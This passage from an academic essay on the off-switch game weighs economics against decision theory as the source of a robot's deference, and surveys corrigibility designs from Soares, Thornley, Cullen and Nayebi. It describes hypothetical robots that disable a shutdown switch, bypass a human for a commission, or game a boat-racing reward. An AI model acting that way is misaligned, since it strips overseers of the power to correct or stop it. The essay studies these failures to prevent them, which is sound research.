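These effects depend on private benefits and private effort, neither of which the original Rob has. They would matter for a robot trained to value its own projects, or for a company whose software earns money from the bookings it recommends, but a theory of shared goals would not account for them.

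### Is honest disagreement a conflict of interest?

The best argument for the agency reading is that, even without a commission, the human and the robot can share a goal and still be in conflict, so one of them must have the final say. Wängberg and colleagues treat the off-switch game as non-cooperative even though the robot's purpose is to benefit the human. They reason that conflict arises when the two "have different ideas about what is good for" her. If the robot thinks she is too irrational to judge, it won't let her decide.

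Their model sorts the possible situations into four types, according to whether the action is good or bad and whether the human judges it correctly. When she judges correctly, she and the robot have identical payoffs. When she judges wrongly, the model replaces her with a perfectly rational player who wants the opposite of what is good for her, and who therefore gains exactly what the robot loses. The robot doesn't know which type of situation it is in.

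The replacement doesn't change the robot's best move, because a person who errs 10% of the time and a person who is hostile 10% of the time press the switch equally often. For the same reason, the calculation can't show that there is a conflict of interest. A faulty sensor with the same error rate would give the same result, even though a sensor has no interests. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* objects that treating an irrational human as someone who minimises utility is unrealistic.

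A better test is to make Alice perfectly reliable, which ends an honest disagreement but not a conflict of interest. The robot that is 90% sure she wants the hotel bypasses her when she errs 10% of the time, but defers once she stops making mistakes. Rob with a commission of 30 bypasses her however good her judgement is, because he wants the bookings she rightly refuses.

The cases also differ in how a penalty affects Alice. The table compares three robots that would bypass her, each given a penalty just large enough to make it defer.

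| Why the robot bypasses Alice | Smallest penalty | Her utility without it | Her utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It earns a commission of 30 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| It is right that she often errs (10%) | 3.6 | 40 | 36.4 |
| It is overconfident and she errs 5% of the time | 2.4 | 10 | 16.7 |

The penalty helps Alice when the robot is biased and harms her when the robot is unbiased and well informed. The last robot wants only what is good for her, but it believes the booking is worth between −1 and 99 when the true range is −40 to 60, so she gains from a rule that makes it obey her.

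This case supports part of the agency reading. Once verdicts are noisy, designers have to decide how to allocate authority, and economists' tools apply to that decision even if the robot and the human want the same thing. A designer who can't tell whether a robot is well informed or overconfident has to weigh a loss of 3.6 against a gain of 6.7, much like an employer who isn't sure how far to trust a new manager. But the argument explains only why a designer would impose deference on the robot, not why the robot in Theorem 1 chooses to defer without any penalty, since there Alice never errs and there is nothing to disagree about.

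The two problems can also occur together. If Rob has a commission and Alice errs 5% of the time, he stops deferring at a bias of about 16 instead of 20.

### Deference without uncertainty

A robot that knows what every action is worth has no reason of its own to ask a human, but it will ask if the penalty for acting without asking is large enough. Several proposals for AI systems obtain deference this way, by changing the robot's payoffs or preferences, so the robot doesn't have to be uncertain about what people want.

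The oldest of these is indifference, which Nate Soares and colleagues examined in 2015. Wängberg and colleagues describe it as designing the utility function to give different outcomes the same utility, so the agent has no reason to resist people who choose between them. In practice, this means giving the robot as much utility for being switched off as it would have expected from carrying on.

In the commission example with b = 30, going ahead after a refusal would be worth −20 + 30 = 10 to Rob. If he receives 10 whenever Alice refuses, deferring is worth 36 + 0.4 × 10 = 40, the same as booking at once. The expected compensation is 4, which equals the penalty that had the same effect.

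The main objection to this scheme, as to Carey's similar reward, is that a trivial benefit is enough to make the robot disable the switch. Thornley (2024) makes the general point in *The shutdown problem* that when an agent is indifferent between two options, the slightest improvement to either one gives it a strict preference. The scheme also removes a robot's existing good reason to ask, because making it indifferent to the switch makes it indifferent to what the human knows. With no commission, going ahead after a refusal would be worth −20 to Rob, so the "compensation" takes 20 away from him. The value of deferring falls from 18 to 10, which eliminates his original incentive of 8.

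Thornley's own approach is to change the structure of the agent's preferences. He proves that, under some modest-looking conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. A second theorem suggests that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A third shows that patient agents will give up some utility now to influence the button later. To be sure that an agent leaves the button alone, designers must therefore make it violate at least one of the conditions.

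One candidate is a preferential gap, which an agent has between two options if it doesn't consider either at least as good as the other. Unlike indifference, a gap can persist when one option improves slightly. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and a musician may remain torn after the law firm adds $100 to its offer. If a robot has such a gap between being shut down now and running longer, a small saving won't make it disable the switch.

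Carissa Cullen and colleagues developed this into a training method in 2026, as Thorstad describes. An agent trained this way is meant to have preferences only between histories of the same length. It would prefer two coins to one in a five-move game, but would have no preference between a five-move game and a two-move game. They trained agents in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. The training rewards agents for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they have, and for choosing evenly between the possible lengths. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both.

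Thorstad objects that longer games are often worth having. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects the game's two coins. A neutral agent presses it about half the time, and would still do so if the longer game contained a thousand more coins. Thorstad compares this to a man who refuses to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off with the money. The man ignores how his choice affects whether he goes to jail, much as the agent ignores how its choice affects how long it can be useful. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. Some loss of performance may be acceptable to designers who mainly fear an agent that resists shutdown. But the agents Thorstad describes still extend the game about half the time, so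 neutrality about its length is a weaker property than leaving the button alone.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* comes closest to writing a penalty into the robot. It gives the robot five separate utilities, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The deference utility is +1 if the robot waits for the human and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. The robot maximises a weighted sum of the five, and the weights satisfy

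α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + B · α₅

Here α₁ is the weight on deference, α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on avoiding irreversible effects and α₅ on the task, whose utility always lies between −B and B. Waiting instead of acting gains the robot 2α₁ from the deference utility. The condition makes this gain larger than 2α₃ + α₄ + 2B · α₅, the most the robot could lose on the truthfulness, reversibility and task utilities. Waiting loses nothing on the switch utility because it leaves the switch as it was. So the robot waits whatever it believes about the task and however unreliable the human is. For Rob, this amounts to a penalty for acting that no commission or confidence about hotels could outweigh.

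*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reaches a similar design without the limit B. The design gives shutdown instructions lexical priority, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying one. The robot must also prefer shutdown only when the human asks for it. Otherwise a strong preference for being off would lead it to shut itself down and do no work.

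These designs depend on the robot having the right penalty instead of learning the right goal. In a revised version of his paper, Nayebi adds a term that discourages the robot from changing its own values or getting a human to change them. He also shows that if the robot learns the five utilities imperfectly, the chance of a failure grows in proportion to the error.

Guaranteed deference can lower the human's payoff even when it works perfectly. In the File Deletion Game, Nayebi's assistant would ask about legacy code as well as modern code, which lowers the woman's expected payoff by 3/4. More importantly, Nayebi proves that obedience and benefit are independent. A robot can defer every time and still leave the human worse off, or it can benefit her on average without deferring. If bookings are worth −10 on average and Alice approves all of them, even the most obedient robot loses her an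 average of 10 per booking. To guarantee that she does not lose on average, Nayebi has to assume that switching off is harmless on average, and that she presses the switch whenever what she knows implies that going ahead would be worse than stopping. Her benefit from the robot's deference therefore still depends on her information, although the deference itself no longer does.

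## Which field deserves credit for the result

Economics offers several ways to make a reluctant robot defer, but the robot in Theorem 1 is already willing to. How much credit economics deserves for the theorem therefore depends on which contribution we mean. A field can raise the question, supply the form of the model, supply the proof, or give later researchers something to build on, and it can do each without the others.

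### What the game's inventors wrote

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the source of their proof, making their "exactly analogous" comparison with the value-of-information theorem in the introduction and again just before Theorem 1. In their conclusion, they said they expected this "tight relationship" to keep a robot from having reasons to mislead the human about her preferences.

"The Off-Switch Game" gives economics two short paragraphs in its review of related work. The first compares the human to a company and the robot to an employee, and says the main difference is that the robot and the human have no "inherent" misalignment. Misalignment arises only because nobody can write down in advance a reward function that gives the right incentive in every situation, which the paper compares to the incomplete contracts that the economist Jean Tirole and others have studied. The second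 paragraph cites Steven Kerr's 1975 paper on incentives that backfire, a survey by Robert Gibbons, and a model by George Baker in which an employer should weaken incentives when the measure of performance is a poor guide to profit. The paper calls Baker's model "somewhat relevant", and its proof uses none of these works.

A count of citations would give the opposite impression. Four of the paper's fifteen references are about incentives or contracts, and none is specifically about the value of information. The paper doesn't cite Good, Howard or Blackwell, probably because the theorem was already textbook material for AI researchers. Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, which the paper cites, has a section on it.

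Talks about the work differ in emphasis. In his January 2017 slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell wrote "cf non-negative value of information" under the theorem and did not mention principals or contracts. The best evidence for the agency side is Hadfield-Menell's *The Off Switch*, an undated set of slides that cites a 2016 preprint. Its stated goal is to design "incentive schemes for artificial agents" that guarantee people can shut them down. One of its theorems concerns a "rational principal", and the value of information does not appear in the slides.

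The slides also explain why an incentive scheme seemed necessary. The human needs an off switch because, when she programs the robot, she doesn't know whether she will later want to turn it off. But a fixed reward function forces her to decide in advance. The robot will disable the switch if the function makes running worth more than being off, and will switch itself off and do no work if the function makes being off worth more.

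Economists would recognise this problem, because people who sign contracts also have to fix the terms before they know what they will want. The solution is less typical of economics, because Hadfield-Menell proposed a robot that shares the human's goal and has to learn what that goal is, rather than a better schedule of rewards. The slides are therefore good evidence that ideas about incentives shaped the question, but weaker evidence that they shaped the answer.

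### Why a robot's instructions have gaps

The worry about switching machines off came from people writing about computers. Turing raised it in 1951, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. Economics helps explain why the designers can't simply tell the machine what they want.

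Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from an ideal that economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's goal, but people can hardly ever write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

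They then match reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in reward functions. The last column of this table adds illustrations from the hotel example.

| Why a contract has gaps | Counterpart in a reward function | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | Side effects that nobody foresaw | Alice never thought to mention floods |
| Working out and drafting the term costs too much | Engineering costs too much | Listing all her dislikes would take longer than booking the hotel herself |
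| A court could not check whether the term applied | No known method can teach it to the machine | Nobody can measure whether a room feels welcoming |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward | Alice expects to correct Rob after the first trip |

Economists also attribute some gaps in contracts to strategy, as when one side keeps quiet about a risk because mentioning it would reveal something valuable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this explanation applies less easily to AI, since designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward function. They mainly conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them instead of treating each one as an accident.

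This explains well why a robot *should* be uncertain about what people want, but gaps in its instructions do not make it uncertain. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Nothing in its reward function indicated that the points were only a rough guide to what its designers wanted. Theorem 1 requires a robot that treats its instructions as incomplete, and its designers have to build it to do so.

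The proof also does not depend on why the robot is uncertain. Rob's doubt about the hotel pool gave him the same incentive to ask as a doubt about Alice's tastes would have. Incomplete contracting therefore explains why the theorem's premise is worth taking seriously, but the proof does not use it.

### Where the form of the model came from

The off-switch game follows a template from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers a person's goals from their behavior. One obvious flaw is that a robot that watches people make coffee might learn to want coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, the robot always aims to serve the human, and it watches her to learn what she wants. The off-switch game takes its common payoffs from this version. In his 2021 thesis, Hadfield-Menell named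 inverse reinforcement learning as the technical starting point of the whole project.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connected their work to economics early on. In the June 2016 version of the cooperative paper, five months before the off-switch paper first appeared, they claimed "strong connections" with the principal-agent problem and formally defined the players as "human or principal" and "robot or agent". But they left out one feature of the economic models, in which agents are people with desires of their own. In AI, they wrote, misalignment arises "entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent". If designers could state the correct reward function, they could program it in.

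The same paper proves that any game of this family reduces to a problem with a single decision maker. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see and gives each of them a rule for what to do next. In the off-switch game, the coordinator would tell the robot to propose the action, and the human to approve it if U is at least zero. Finding the best pair of strategies then means finding the coordinator's best plan. Problems in which both partners have private information are usually much harder, because a planner has to keep track of everything that each of them might have seen. Here only the human has private information, and it consists of one fixed fact about what she wants. (The reduction in this simple form doesn't cover the File Deletion Game, where the robot has private information too.)

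The model therefore looks like a relationship between a principal and an agent, but planners can solve it as one person's decision. This also makes it similar to earlier work on software assistants, such as *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), in which Alan Fern and colleagues studied an assistant that infers a user's hidden goal from her actions and helps her reach it. Hadfield-Menell's thesis restates the off-switch game as a two-step problem of a kind he called functionally similar to theirs. Fern and colleagues treated the user as part of the assistant's environment, while the cooperative framework makes her a player. This difference matters when she might change her behaviour to teach the robot, but not for the proof of Theorem 1, where her behaviour is a fixed rule.

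### Earlier programs that knew when to ask

AI researchers applied the value of information to machines long before the off-switch game. One of them was Russell, who wrote *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) with Eric Wefald. They considered a program that must either keep computing or act now. The value of a further computation is the improvement it is expected to make to the program's choice, minus the loss from the delay. A chess program with only one legal move gains nothing by computing further. This is the reasoning behind Good's theorem with a penalty for delay added, but the information comes from the program's own calculations, whereas in the off-switch game it comes from a person.

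Eric Horvitz came much closer in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's email and helped to schedule meetings. It could go ahead by itself, ask the user first, or do nothing, and it chose by comparing their expected utilities. The robot in the off-switch game has almost the same three options.

A version with hotels shows how near this is to Theorem 1. Suppose a booking gains 10 if Alice wants it and loses 10 if she doesn't, and asking her costs 1. If p is the probability that she wants it, the options have these values:

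Booking at once: 20p − 10

Asking first: 10p − 1

Doing nothing: 0

Asking is best when p is between 10% and 90%. If asking costs nothing, it is best for every p strictly between 0 and 1, which is Theorem 1 for an action with two possible values. Horvitz had no reason to state this result, because he wanted to know when an interruption was worth the annoyance, and that problem disappears if asking is free. He also didn't consider whether the program might try to stop the user from interfering.

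Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr supplied another part of the idea in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). They represented uncertainty about a person's utility function as a probability distribution, which a program might learn from similar people. The program asks the question with the highest value of information, updates its beliefs, and stops once the expected loss from deciding immediately is small enough. Their paper therefore included both a machine's uncertainty about what a human wants and a way of calculating the value of her answers, sixteen years before the off-switch paper. But their program only gives advice, and asking a question doesn't commit it to anything.

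Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added the idea of treating a press of the off switch as a human's answer to a machine's question. This turned a familiar result about when a machine should ask into one about when it would let someone switch it off. They also worked out how the machine's incentive to allow this changes when the human makes mistakes. These are real contributions, although the mathematics behind Theorem 1 was old.

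### Economists use the theorem too

The proof belongs to decision theory in the sense that it needs no premise about employers, contracts or authority. But decision theory and economics share much of their mathematics, so an economist could reasonably object to assigning the value of information to another field. Raiffa and Schlaifer, whose formula gives Δ for normal beliefs, worked at Harvard Business School. In *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (1983), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart used Blackwell's ordering to compare signals about an employee's effort, and showed that a better signal in Blackwell's sense never makes a given level of effort more expensive for the employer to obtain.

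That objection is fair, but it doesn't support the agency reading, which concerns the relation between two parties rather than university departments. Grossman and Hart's employer needs a signal because the employee would rather not work hard, whereas the robot needs one because it doesn't know what the human wants. The information also flows the other way, from the principal to the agent. Economists have studied principals who know things their agents don't, as Eric Maskin and Tirole did in 1990, but the agents in those models still have interests of their own.

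In contract theory, that conflict disappears if the principal can "sell the firm" to the agent for a fixed sum, which requires an agent who has enough money and doesn't mind risk. The agent then keeps all the profits and so has every reason to make the best decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that the equivalent for a robot is to give it the true human utility function as its reward. The robot in the off-switch game has that reward from the start, though it doesn't know exactly what the function is. The game therefore starts with the agency problem already solved in this way, and the robot only has to learn what the function is.

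### What later research took from economics

Most of the technical work on the game itself has drawn on the theory of information. Neth examined the conditions of Good's theorem, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* extended Blackwell's ordering to two players. Economics has had more influence on the broader problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

Some of this influence consists of suggestions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get less creative teaching, so a fixed salary can be better. By the same reasoning, designers of a self-driving car might have to reward speed less than they could, because a strong reward for speed would lead the car to neglect considerate driving, which is harder to measure.

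They also suggest that a robot's willingness to seek human input could signal its goals, because a badly aligned robot loses more by being overruled. The commission example supports this, since Rob defers voluntarily only if his bias is below 20. If he could have bypassed Alice and didn't, she learns that his bias is no higher than that. But they note that a robot could ask often about choices where it has little to lose and go ahead alone where it disagrees with the human most, so counting its questions is not enough to judge its goals.

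Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their favourite lesson from law. Suppose a worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it, though the contract never mentions vases, because courts and customs fill in the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. A rule against breaking things would not fully solve the problem, since breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes contained urgent medical supplies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that robots will have to learn to predict what a community would condemn, which they regard as a different task from learning one person's preferences.

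Hadfield-Menell's thesis turns part of the analogy into theorems. It considers a robot whose reward covers only some of the things a person cares about, when everything the person cares about competes for the same resources. For example, suppose Rob divides a budget of 100 between location and quiet. Alice's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts, but she has told him only about location.

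| Spent on location | Spent on quiet | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

Rob's efforts help the human at first, but then her utility falls without limit as the amount spent on quiet approaches zero. The thesis gives general conditions under which this happens with any fixed, incomplete reward. One remedy is for the human to check on the robot regularly and either revise its reward or stop it. Hadfield-Menell compares this to contracts that the parties plan to renegotiate.

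That remedy assumes that the human can stop the robot and change its reward. The thesis takes up this assumption in the next chapter, with the off-switch game. The theorem's place in this argument about incomplete incentives is probably the strongest point in favour of the agency reading, because without the argument the theorem would be a small exercise in the value of information. But although the argument makes the theorem important, the proof does not depend on it. The same theorem could have been used in a different argument, for example one about robots that lack facts their users know.

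Others doubt that we can learn much about AI from economists' existing results. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, examined Robin Hanson's claim that this literature is strong evidence against some predictions of catastrophe. They found that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out the unpleasant surprises that people worry about. After an extensive search and conversations with several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also warn that small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions.

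Carlier and Davidson are more hopeful about new models, especially for estimating how much AI agents could gain for themselves when people can't monitor them perfectly. They also object that most of the literature assumes somebody can enforce contracts, which might be impossible with a very powerful AI. This doubt may be too strong. A commenter replied that the "contract" in this analogy is the motivation that designers build into the AI, which the AI has its own reasons to preserve. The reply works for the robot in the off-switch game, because its goal leads it to defer without a court. It is less reassuring if the designers have built in the wrong goal.

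### Citing the result as a success for the analogy

Researchers still use the economic framework. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) repeats the comparison between misspecified rewards and incomplete contracts, and LaCroix uses the principal-agent framework to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. These claims are about the alignment problem as a whole. They don't depend on the off-switch theorem, and it would give them little support.

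The theorem would count as a success for the principal-agent analogy only if some prediction about principals and agents carried over to robots. The standard prediction is that an employee who can ignore the boss unnoticed will sometimes do so, unless pay or the threat of a penalty deters him. The robot in Theorem 1 could bypass the human but chooses not to, with neither pay nor penalty. Economic theory predicts the same behavior when there is no conflict of interest, so the theorem doesn't refute it, but in that special case a contract has nothing to correct.

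A defender of the analogy could answer that real robots will not share people's goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that once designers have trained a system on a reward that differs from what people value, the two sides have conflicting goals and each may act strategically against the other. This is a good reason to study principal-agent models of AI, but also a reason not to credit them with Theorem 1, since the theorem's assumptions exclude a robot with the wrong goal.

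An accurate citation would credit the theory of incomplete contracts with explaining why designers can't give a robot complete instructions, and the value of information with explaining why an uncertain robot defers. This matters in practice because someone who mistakes the theorem for a result about employment might try to preserve a robot's deference by monitoring it more closely or changing its rewards. In the game, if a robot has become wrongly confident about what the human wants, closer monitoring wouldn't restore its incentive to defer, and a new reward would do so only if it rewarded deference regardless of what the robot believed.
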